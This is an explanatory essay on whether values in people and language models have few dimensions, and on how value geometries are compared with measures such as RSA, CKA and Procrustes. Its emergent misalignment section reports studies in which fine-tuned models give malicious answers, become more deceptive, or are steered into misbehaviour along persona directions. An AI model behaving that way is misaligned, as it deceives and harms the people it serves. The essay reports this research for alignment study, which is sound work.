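Each p is one component's share of the variance. Here D is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. Two equal components would give 2.

### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people's values are learnable only because they have few dimensions. The argument has four steps:

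1. Evolution proceeds by small genetic changes. For such changes to adjust behaviour locally, motivation must pass through a small number of narrow channels.
2. Human behaviour therefore depends on a few summary signals, not on a long list of separate rewards.
3. The fewer the signals, the fewer observations an observer needs to infer what someone values.
4. Human values may therefore be learnable, whereas values with a thousand independent dimensions would not be.

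In the post, the inconsistency of human values is a sign of compression, since a brain that reduces many considerations to a few signals will lose some of the distinctions between them. Many writers on AI safety instead treat this inconsistency as an obstacle to learning human values.

The third step relies on a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning from an expert's demonstrations:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

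Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of features that the expert's reward depends on, ε is the tolerated error, and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. With the post's values of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following values of m.

| Expert looks ahead | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
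| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Reducing k from 1,000 to 10 cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of nearly 200. But the formula gives a sufficient number, which the post treats as the number required, and a learner might need far fewer. If the figures were minimums, even ten-dimensional values would be impractical to infer, since nobody is going to collect 120 million demonstrations of one person's behaviour.

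The formula also assumes that the learner already knows the k features and only has to learn how the expert weighs them. Finding the right ten features would take more data, and according to the post, mapping the bottleneck could still prove too hard. The method aims for behaviour that scores about as well as the expert's, which doesn't require recovering the expert's true reward, so it may not distinguish between different values that lead to the same choices.

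One commenter also objected to the first step, pointing out that any effective learner needs a strong preference for simple solutions, so a genetic bottleneck may not be what keeps values simple. The commenter added that simple reward signals can produce complicated values, because a person's experiences contain far more information than the signals do. The genome is small, which suggests that people are born with at most a few hundred simple value-generating mechanisms, each about as complex as a crude face detector. In response to *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, a reader asked whether this contradicts the view that human values are complex. It need not if experience supplies the remaining complexity, as the commenter's second point suggests.

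Even if the argument holds for people, it doesn't apply to AI systems. Their designers did not have to route motivation through a few channels, and the post's author accepts that this may make the systems' values harder to infer.

### Learning one person's preferences from a few comparisons

Reward models provide more direct evidence that fewer dimensions reduce the need for data. These models predict which of two responses a person will prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of basic rewards from many users and treats each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes user u's reward for response y to prompt x as

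r(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w

The vector e(x, y) contains d numbers that a frozen language model computes from the prompt and response. The matrix V has K columns, one for each basic reward, and all users share it. Only the K weights in w are specific to user u. If d were 4,096 and K were 5, a new user would add five unknown numbers instead of 4,096.

Learning only a new user's weights appears to take far fewer comparisons than training a separate reward model for that user. *LoRe* is designed to learn the weights from a handful of comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that a reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed more than 500 to reach full performance.

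The bottleneck post proposes a similar test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. The figure of 500 doesn't refute this, because a model that sees only one user must learn the relevant dimensions as well as the weights. Success with a shared basis doesn't confirm it either, because the basis only needs to capture how users differ, given everything the frozen model already represents. A preference that all users share, such as for answers in the language of the question, doesn't add a dimension. Low-rank reward models therefore show that disagreements between users have few components, but not that their values have a short description.

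The post cites two other findings, which concern different kinds of dimension. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applied PCA to human preference data. Among the first 100 of 2,048 components, most of those that predicted preferences well came before number 40, which suggests dozens of useful components rather than ten. In the other study, four components were enough to reproduce nearly all the effect of preference training on a model, although describing most of the variance would take many more, since those four held only about 15 per cent of it.

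### Emergent misalignment as evidence

As further support, a commenter on the post cited emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow bad task can make a model misbehave broadly. For instance, GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The commenter inferred that models have a concept of general evil that connects bad code, false medical advice and support for Hitler. They argued that since one or a few directions often control it, a very small part of activation space must underlie a model's understanding of morality.

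There is strong evidence that a few internal features can control a model's values. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest represented a "toxic persona". Steering the original model towards it caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment.

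Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four subject areas, and these sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have blocked the fine-tuning itself and not only the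 generalisation of its effects.

Neither study counted the dimensions of misalignment. Wang and colleagues got ten features by filtering for the strongest, and Nadaf chose to extract four directions per area. One direction can be enough to cause misalignment without being the only one that does. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

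The term "low-dimensional" can also overstate how few dimensions hold the information. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses it because ten components held 60 to 70 per cent of the misalignment information in the activations, but at least 30 per cent lay outside those components.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured the change in eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. One component accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variation. The participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of dimensions, was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the data.

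This result is partly due to the calculation. Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average profile to find which behaviours change together within a dataset. This removes differences between datasets, such as one encouraging deception and another discrimination. The remaining variation is largely between models, which differed greatly in overall susceptibility. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase in misbehaviour, the average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

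The smaller components also help distinguish models, as the second component did for models C and D in the example. Here, the second component held only 9.8 per cent of the variance and mostly reflected deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard eight-question test of misalignment, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what sampling error would produce. Deception was the most common source of large differences. A developer who relied on the overall score could miss a model that had become unusually deceptive.

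### One direction for "elephant"

Another commenter replied that goodness isn't simple just because one direction can control it. A model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number is useful only to a recipient that already has the concept of an elephant. Similarly, a goodness direction represents the model's assessment of how good something is, and the knowledge behind that assessment is stored elsewhere.

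The first commenter largely agreed, and said that knowledge is in the weights that the direction activates. The commenter then suggested an upper limit of eight gigabytes on its size, because a model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it stores. That limit is loose, since the human genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes. The commenter also guessed that if people rated the goodness of many actions, fewer than ten principal components would explain most of the variation, and the first would be goodness in general. This may well be right, but the claim that there are few components would need its own evidence.

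The elephant reply is a sound objection to the claim that values have a short description. Emergent misalignment doesn't show that values have few components either, because it only shows how they respond to one kind of intervention. Many different components could shift together under that intervention, just as everything on a tray slides the same way when someone tilts it.

### Two, three, five or many

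Studies that map values directly differ in the number of dimensions they use. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports five factors. *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniVaR, which represents a model's values as a long vector. The table lists these alongside two maps of human values.

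| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | People's ratings of 56 values | Two axes |
| Zheng and colleagues | People's rankings of 140 statements | Three viewpoints |
| Ye and colleagues | Scores of 693 model-and-prompt combinations on 123 values | Five factors |
| Cahyawijaya and colleagues | Value-related answers from language models | Many dimensions, unnamed |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Schwartz's four larger groups need only two axes because they form two opposed pairs. The five factors that Ye and colleagues found were risk-taking, rule-following, social responsibility, self-competence and rationality. The first two had a correlation of −0.55, so they too are partly opposite ends of one dimension. Ye and colleagues report that the five also form a circle, but the only ten correlations between five factors are little evidence for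 any shape.

Ye and colleagues took their values from text written by language models, so that a human theory would not limit the list. Removing near-duplicates left 123 values. They gave 33 models 21 different prompts each, asked each model-prompt combination one question per value, and used a language model to score the answers. In a PCA of the scores, components after the fifth or sixth each added little. They kept five components and dropped values that did not clearly fit them.

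The five factors described the models' answers better than Schwartz's values did. On a standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four groups and 0.23 for his ten values. But researchers usually look for at least 0.90, so even the five factors don't describe the data well.

The prompts may also have shaped the factors. Twenty of the 21 steered the models towards particular values from Schwartz's theory. Ye and colleagues argue that favouring a value does not change how it relates to others. But the prompts determined much of the variation between the 693 combinations, and PCA can only find factors within that variation. Risk-taking correlated at −0.78 with Schwartz's security, and self-competence at 0.66 with achievement, so these two "new" factors seem closely related to values already in his theory. Rationality had no close counterpart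 among Schwartz's values.

UniVaR represents a model's values as a long vector instead of using a fixed list of values. Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained it on the answers of eight language models, without human labels, and then used it to compare 15 models across 25 languages and cultures. The vector can record differences that nobody thought to name, but its designers choose its length, so the length doesn't show that values need that many dimensions. Researchers could test this by shortening the vector step by step until it no longer distinguishes models with different priorities.

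### When the method determines the answer

The number of items limits the number of dimensions, because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions after the analyst subtracts their average. Reblitz-Richardson's six probes, for example, could span at most five.

The list of items also limits which dimensions a study can find. Rationality emerged as a factor in the study by Ye and colleagues because the list included objectivity, logic, neutrality and reliance on evidence. A questionnaire without such items could not have revealed it. The number of items on each topic also affects which components look important. Of the 92 values that remained in the five factors, 43 belonged to social responsibility and only four to rationality. A list with 40 words for careful reasoning might have reversed their order, even with the same models.

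*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores each model on Schwartz's ten values and places it on a fixed map built from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people. Using a fixed map makes comparisons between models repeatable, but two models that differ only in something the ten values leave out will land on the same spot.

Flattening data into two dimensions can create a shape that isn't there. Suppose four statements, A to D, lie at equal steps along a single political scale, so the true distances are 1 for one step, 2 for two and 3 for three. Many measures of difference level off for distant statements, because two statements with no supporters in common can't get any less alike. If the measured distances are 1, 1.73 and 2, the points no longer fit on a line but do fit on four consecutive corners of a regular hexagon. The plot then shows an arc, even though the statements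 differ in only one respect. With more statements, the ends can curl towards each other until the arc resembles a ring with a gap. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect.

Anyone who finds a circle of values in a two-dimensional plot should check the original distances, because the values on either side of the gap are close to each other in a true ring but among the furthest apart in a horseshoe. The circle that Han and colleagues found in a projection of ten values needs this check more than the result from Abootorabi and colleagues, who compared all 190 cosines with the theory before any projection.

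## When two value geometries count as a match

Anyone who compares two value geometries has to decide which differences to ignore, and each similarity measure builds in a particular choice. Two street maps of a town, for example, can match even if one has south at the top and the other uses a larger scale. A mirror image is a more serious error because it turns every left into a right.

### Which differences to ignore

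Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call two sets of points equivalent if a transformation from some chosen family turns one set into the other. A suitable measure gives a perfect score to equivalent sets and to no others. Researchers usually choose from these families:

- Shifts (moving every point by the same amount), rotations and reflections keep all distances.
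- Uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same number.
- Invertible linear maps can stretch one axis more than another or slant the axes, which changes both distances and angles.

It makes sense to ignore at least some reflections because the order of a model's activations is arbitrary. Swapping two activations turns (2, 5) into (5, 2), which is a reflection across the diagonal. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) disregards reflections for this reason.

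A measure that ignores every invertible linear map is too permissive for comparing value geometries, even though the next layer of a network can undo such a map and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such a measure can't tell most sets of points apart once there are at least as many activations as points. Studies of values are well within this range. With 20 values and several thousand activations, some invertible linear map will carry almost any 20 arrows exactly onto almost any other 20, so almost every pair of models would appear to match perfectly.

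### Four measures on one example

Suppose two systems each arrange four values along a line. System 1 has universalism at 0, benevolence at 1, achievement at 4 and power at 6. System 2 has them at 0, 2, 5 and 6. Four common measures give this pair different scores.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | The order of all the distances | 0.89 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation or reflection | 1 (0 is perfect) |
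| CKA | Dot products measured from the centre | 0.96 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which values are closest to which | 1 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from the distance between every pair of values.

| Pair | System 1 | System 2 | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism, benevolence | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Universalism, achievement | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Universalism, power | 6 | 6 | 0 |
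| Benevolence, achievement | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Benevolence, power | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Achievement, power | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The usual version ranks the distances in each system and correlates the ranks. Here the distances happen to be the numbers 1 to 6 in both systems, so they are their own ranks. With m pairs and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1))

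which gives 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The two tables need not come from the same kind of data. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe comparisons between brain activity and behaviour, and researchers could likewise compare one model's activations with another's choices. The distance they choose matters, though. Some versions of RSA use one minus the correlation between two lists of activations, and a rotation can change that number.

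Procrustes comparison lays one map on top of the other and measures the gaps that remain. If X and Y hold the centred positions of the same items in two systems, the distance is

d = minimum over Q of |XQ − Y|

where Q is any rotation or reflection. Subtracting each system's average leaves (−2.75, −1.75, 1.25, 3.25) and (−3.25, −1.25, 1.75, 2.75). Flipping one of the lines would only make the fit worse. Each value is 0.5 away from its counterpart, so the distance is √(4 × 0.25), or 1. Doubling both maps would double this figure, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, so researchers often scale the maps to the same size first. The distance also has a practical meaning. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, with suitable normalization, a small Procrustes distance limits how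 much two systems can differ, on average, in what a researcher can decode from them.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its simplest form, also begins by centring the maps. It then multiplies the positions of every pair of items (or takes their dot product, if the map has several dimensions). In system 1, universalism and benevolence are on the same side of the centre and give 4.8, while universalism and power are on opposite sides and give −8.9. If K and L are the full tables of products for the two systems, CKA is the cosine between them:

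CKA = (K · L) / (|K| |L|)

This comes to 0.96 in the example. Items far from the centre give the largest products, so they influence the score most.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that an item keeps:

S = average over items i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the sets of the k items closest to i in each system. With k = 1 the example scores 1, because universalism and benevolence are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, and so are achievement and power. With k = 3 any two systems would score 1, because each value's three nearest neighbours are all the other values. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) makes the same point about larger sets. A low score can also be hard to interpret. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used this measure to argue that vision and language models are growing more alike, but its highest score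 in one comparison was 0.16, and it leaves open whether that is strong or poor alignment.

Scores from different measures are therefore not interchangeable. The measures can even disagree about which two systems are most alike, as they did when Zheng and colleagues compared models with people. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) sort the criteria for a match by strength in *From Plato to Aristotle*. If two systems agree on all distances up to a common scale, they must agree on the order of the distances, and if they agree on the order, they must have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold, as the example shows. Shi and colleagues argue that several studies reached conflicting conclusions about the same vision and language models because they applied criteria of different strengths.

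You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, varied the strength directly. They counted each shared neighbour only to the extent that the two models agreed on its distance, with the weight

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances after scaling and a smaller τ is stricter. Agreement weakened as they lowered τ from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. They conclude that models agree more on which items are related than on how far apart they are. But even the middle setting is severe. If the two distances differ by 1 per cent, a shared neighbour gets a weight of 0.37, and if they differ by 5 per cent, it gets less than 0.01. Two models could fail this test and still have quite similar distances.

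### The same distances with opposite preferences

Suppose a seller's assistant can stay silent about a fault (A), hint at it (B) or disclose it (C). One system gives these options utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and another gives them 0, −1 and −3. In both systems, the utilities of A and B differ by 1, those of B and C by 2, and those of A and C by 3. All four measures therefore give a perfect match, although the first system would disclose the fault and the second would stay silent.

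Klabunde and colleagues give a set of points and its negative as an intuitive example of equivalence. That is reasonable for activations, because a positive number could mean either more fairness or less. But the sign of a utility shows whether something is wanted or avoided.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes that much of the mathematical work on shape allows rotations but not reflections. This restriction would detect the reversal on a line, but on a plane a half-turn moves (3, 0) to (−3, 0), so the two systems match again. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a half-turn is possible there too.

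The sign must come from something with a fixed meaning, such as the options themselves. Klabunde and colleagues warn against comparing outputs with measures designed for activations, because a measure that ignores the order of the outputs can score two models as equivalent when they are certain of different answers. Mazeika and colleagues compared utilities using cosine similarity, which involves no rotation and so gives −1 for the two assistants.

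### Layouts and choices can come apart

A model that advises a town council might place three proposals on a fairness axis and a security axis. The status quo is at (0, 0), fairer school admissions at (3, 0) and better street lighting at (0, 4). A later layer multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and recommends the proposal with the highest score. The table compares this model with two variants. It lists the distances from the status quo to admissions, from the status quo to lighting, and from admissions to lighting.

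| Model | Admissions | Weights (fairness, security) | Distances | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0) | 1, 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 3, 4 | Lighting |
| Stretched | (6, 0) | 0.5, 1 | 6, 4, 7.2 | 0, 3, 4 | Lighting |
| Reweighted | (3, 0) | 2, 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 6, 4 | Admissions |

The stretched model gives the same advice as the original in every case, but in its geometry the proposal closest to the status quo is now lighting instead of admissions. The reweighted model has exactly the original geometry but gives different advice.

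Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes. In a network with two linear layers, W₁ and W₂, any invertible matrix Q can change the activations between them without changing the output:

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

They also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, plotted as points, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before, even though the layout of the points now had nothing to do with digits.

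Ordinary training would not produce elephant-shaped layouts, and Braun and colleagues identify conditions under which the layout does reflect the task. They prove that two-layer linear networks with the smallest weights for a task all share a single table of similarities. Requiring networks to withstand random changes to their weights also leads to one table, but requiring them to withstand noisy inputs or generalize to new data does not. Training methods that favour small weights may therefore help explain why separately trained networks often resemble one another. However, the two kinds of economical solution generally have different tables, so networks that compute the same function can still score below 1 on RSA. These proofs do not extend to language models.

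*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they are functionally similar for every task that depends on that input. Functional similarity here means that ideal final layers could make equally good predictions from either representation. The models' actual final layers may still use the information differently, as the reweighted model does, so the result does not rule that model out.

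A common test of functional similarity is stitching, in which researchers train a small converter to feed one model's activations into the later layers of another. Almudévar and Ortega show why stitching has to work in both directions. A model that registers both fairness and loyalty can supply the information for one that uses only fairness, but the second model can't supply the loyalty information the first one uses. Even then, stitching can still match models with opposite preferences, because the converter can learn to multiply by −1.

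Psychologists have a method for systems that share axes but stretch them differently. INDSCAL, a form of multidimensional scaling that Muttenthaler and colleagues mention for studying differences between individuals, fits one map to everybody along with a personal weight for each axis:

d² = w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)²

Here x and y are two items on the shared map. The stretched model fits this formula perfectly, with a weight of 4 for fairness and 1 for security. These weights measure how much each axis contributes to dissimilarity, not how much it counts in a decision. Fairness has no more influence on the stretched model's advice than on the original's, despite its weight of 4.

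### What else a match has to pass

Before treating a geometric match as evidence of shared values, researchers also need to compare the systems' preferences:

- Sign: Researchers should check that both systems favour the same end of each axis. A few choices between options at opposite ends will usually settle this, and if the axis comes from activations, steering along it shows which way it pushes each system's choices.
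- Weights: They should find out how much of one value each system would give up for another. The original council model would accept a loss of one unit of security for a gain of slightly more than one unit of fairness. The reweighted model would do so for slightly more than half a unit.
- Behaviour: They should use the shared map and one system's weights to predict the other's choices in new situations. Errors here would reveal anything that the map leaves out, such as a rule against lying that applies whatever the scores are.

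The behavioural test is the most important of these, because a system can pass the other two on the options used to draw the map and still act differently elsewhere. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations closer to people's do not always lead to more humanlike behaviour. If the behavioural test succeeds but the geometry doesn't match, as with the stretched model, the two systems share priorities in the situations tested but encode them differently. That is good enough for someone who only wants to know what the systems will do, but not for someone who hopes to transfer a steering direction from one to the other, because the same push along the fairness axis would have half the effect on the stretched model's scores.

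### Agreement among close items

RSA gives every pair of items the same weight, and most pairs are far apart. If 20 values form four groups of five, 150 of the 190 pairs join values from different groups. Two systems could therefore score high just because they have the same groups in the same places.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, developed a version of RSA that can concentrate on close items:

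r = Σ w(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √(Σ w(u − ū)² × Σ w(v − v̄)²)

Here u and v are the ranks of a pair's distance in the two models, w is the pair's weight, and ū and v̄ are the weighted averages of the ranks. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary RSA. In the simplest local version, a pair has weight 1 if either item is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise.

To show that close and distant items can give opposite results, they simulated 20 points in five clusters and altered them in two ways.

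| Change to the clusters | Closest points | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the clusters but kept each one's internal layout | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Kept the clusters in place but shuffled the points inside each | −0.16 | 0.93 |

They then compared 16 language models, from BERT, an early text encoder, to Llama 2 and Mistral with seven billion parameters. The models processed 10,000 sentences from each of two large collections of web text. With neighbourhoods of 50 sentences, the average agreement between models was about 0.10. It rose to about 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 2,000, and to about 0.53 when all pairs counted equally. The models agreed fairly well on the broad layout of the sentences, but much less on how they ranked the distances between nearby sentences.

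The size of this gap is uncertain because the local version keeps pairs that are close in only one of the two models. These pairs rank low in one model and usually higher in the other, which lowers the correlation. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of distances as independent gives unrelated models a score of about −0.6 on the closest pairs, compared with 0 on ordinary RSA. An agreement of 0.10 is therefore well above chance, and comparing it directly with 0.53 exaggerates the difference. Wu and Khosla also used weights that fall smoothly with distance in both models, which don't have the same bias, and still found lower agreement for close sentences. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, because close pairs differ so little in distance that a small error can change their order.

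When Wu and Khosla grouped sentences by linguistic relationship instead of by distance, most of the gap disappeared. They took 150 sentences of each of five types and had a language model write 50 related sentences for each one. Agreement between the models was 0.48 across the original sentences, 0.50 within groups of paraphrases, and 0.44 within groups that kept the same relationship but changed the people or things involved. Only groups with the same grammar and different content were clearly lower, at 0.33. Two models can agree on distinctions between sentences with nearly the same meaning, so low agreement among the nearest neighbours doesn't imply that they disagree about every fine distinction.

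The difference between coarse and fine agreement matters for values because many hard choices are between similar options. Two assistants with the same coarse map will probably both distinguish helping a patient from robbing one. The map is much less useful for predicting whether they would tell the patient bad news today or wait until a relative arrives, since both options are kind and honest to some degree. A safety team that relied on overall RSA could miss disagreement in these cases. When a hard choice is between very different options, such as a career and a family, the weights matter more than the local geometry. Wu and Khosla used general English sentences and fairly small models, so measuring the gap for values would require repeating the test with moral dilemmas and current models.

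### What the agreement rests on

Two models might place "The president advised the doctor" close to the same sentences merely because both recognise the words "president" and "doctor". Wu and Khosla's counterfactual RSA tests for this by changing the sentences that one of the models reads. For model A, they compute the distance between each pair of original sentences, i and j. For model B, they compute the distance between the original sentence i and a changed version of sentence j:

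Dᴬ(i, j) = distance(A(i), A(j))

Dᴮ(i, j) = distance(B(i), B(changed j))

They correlate the two tables and subtract that correlation from the ordinary RSA score. A large drop means the agreement depends on what they changed.

Swapping who did what to whom made almost no difference, so the agreement on those sentences did not depend on whether someone advised a doctor or was advised by one. Changing the sentence structure or the order of events also had little effect. Changing negation, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", reduced agreement from 0.43 to 0.18.

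The contrast is not entirely fair, because the negation test replaces some words and the role swap only moves them. Wu and Khosla reply that the effect of negation grew through the middle layers, which suggests it involves more than vocabulary. The test also changes the input to only one model. The drop shows that this model responds to negation, but the other might respond differently or not at all.

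In another experiment, rewording the sentences for one model reduced agreement only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order reduced it to 0.22. Agreement therefore depends on more than which words are present. But when both models read the same lists of made-up words, they agreed at 0.31, so a moderate RSA score can arise without shared understanding of meaning or shared values.

Researchers could apply the same test to value geometries by changing the morally relevant part of each item. For example, swapping the two people in "The manager lied to the auditor" should change who is at fault without changing the vocabulary. If two models agree on a set of such sentences and their agreement stays the same after the swap, it probably comes from the topic of lying at work rather than a shared judgement about who did wrong.

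## Comparing value geometry between models of different sizes

If small and large models arranged values in the same way, researchers could map the values of a small open model and use the map for a large closed one. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, gives some reason to expect this. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as different shadows of the same world. As evidence, Huh and colleagues showed that better language models matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar.

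*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this evidence came from how researchers measured similarity. Larger models usually have more activations per layer and more layers, and both raise common similarity scores, even between models that have nothing in common.

### Width and chance similarity

Suppose two unrelated models each give 20 values random positions in 4,096 dimensions, with every coordinate drawn from a standard bell curve. The dot product of a value's position vector with itself is about 4,096, while the dot product of two different vectors is typically about 64 in size (the square root of 4,096). Each model's table of dot products therefore has 20 large numbers on its diagonal and 380 small ones elsewhere. CKA, the cosine between the two tables, is close to 1 because both tables have this pattern, whatever the values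 are.

The exact level depends on the number of items, n, and the number of dimensions, d. When the two tables K and L are multiplied together, their random variations cancel, which leaves about (n − 1)d². In |K|² and |L|² the variations are squared and can't cancel, so they add about n(n − 1)d. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ (n − 1)d² / ((n − 1)d² + n(n − 1)d) = d / (d + n)

For 20 values in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.995. When d is much smaller than n, the formula is roughly d/n, the growth rate that Gröger and colleagues derive.

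Real activations don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, so their chance score is lower. The same calculation works if d is the effective number of dimensions, measured by the participation ratio. With 50 effective dimensions, two unrelated models would still score about 0.71 on 20 values. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of items, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, even when the true similarity is low.

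Other measures behave differently, as this table of chance scores for 4,096 evenly used dimensions shows.

| Measure | 1,024 items | 20 values |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.01 (10 neighbours) | 0.16 (3 neighbours) |
| RSA | 0 | 0 |

For nearest neighbours, the chance score is k/(n − 1) at any width, because that is the probability that a given neighbour in one model is also among the k neighbours in the other. RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance, so its chance score stays near zero at any width. Procrustes comparison has the same weakness as CKA, since a rotation can map any set of 20 mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other such set.

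### Depth and the best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Even if the scores are random, the highest will usually be higher for the deeper models because it is chosen from more pairs.

If random scores vary around a mean μ with a typical spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

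μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. For 20 values, chance RSA scores have a spread of roughly 0.07. The best of 144 independent scores would then average about 0.19, and the best of 2,304 about 0.25. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the real increase smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage. RSA therefore avoids the effect of width but not that of depth.

Neither effect explains why resemblance to the Schwartz circle rose with model size, because Abootorabi and colleagues used a rank correlation and chose layers by how well each separated the two kinds of answer. Neither effect explains the convergence of utilities either, because each outcome has only one utility per model. Noise in the smaller models remains the main alternative explanation for both trends.

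### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth by finding out what score the same procedure gives when the items no longer correspond:

1. Compute the similarity score with the items correctly paired. If the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, include that search.
2. Shuffle the items in one model, so that its "fairness" might be paired with the other model's "power". Apply the same shuffle to every layer and repeat the whole calculation, including the search.
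3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times.
4. Sort the real score together with the shuffled scores, and take the one 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
5. Rescale the real score T so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (T − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2 gives a calibrated score of 0.5. A raw CKA of 0.998 with a threshold of 0.996 also gives 0.5, but a change of just 0.001 in the raw CKA would move the calibrated score by 0.25. With only 20 values, calibration corrects CKA's inflated scores but doesn't make them precise, so RSA is a better choice.

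The search for the best layers has to be part of each repetition. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the score still rose with depth.

Shuffling also assumes that any item could equally well have been paired with any other, which can be false for value data. If "caring" and "concern for all people" come partly from the same arguments, a free shuffle separates them and makes the real pairing look more impressive than it should. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that keep grouped items together.

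### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
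| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

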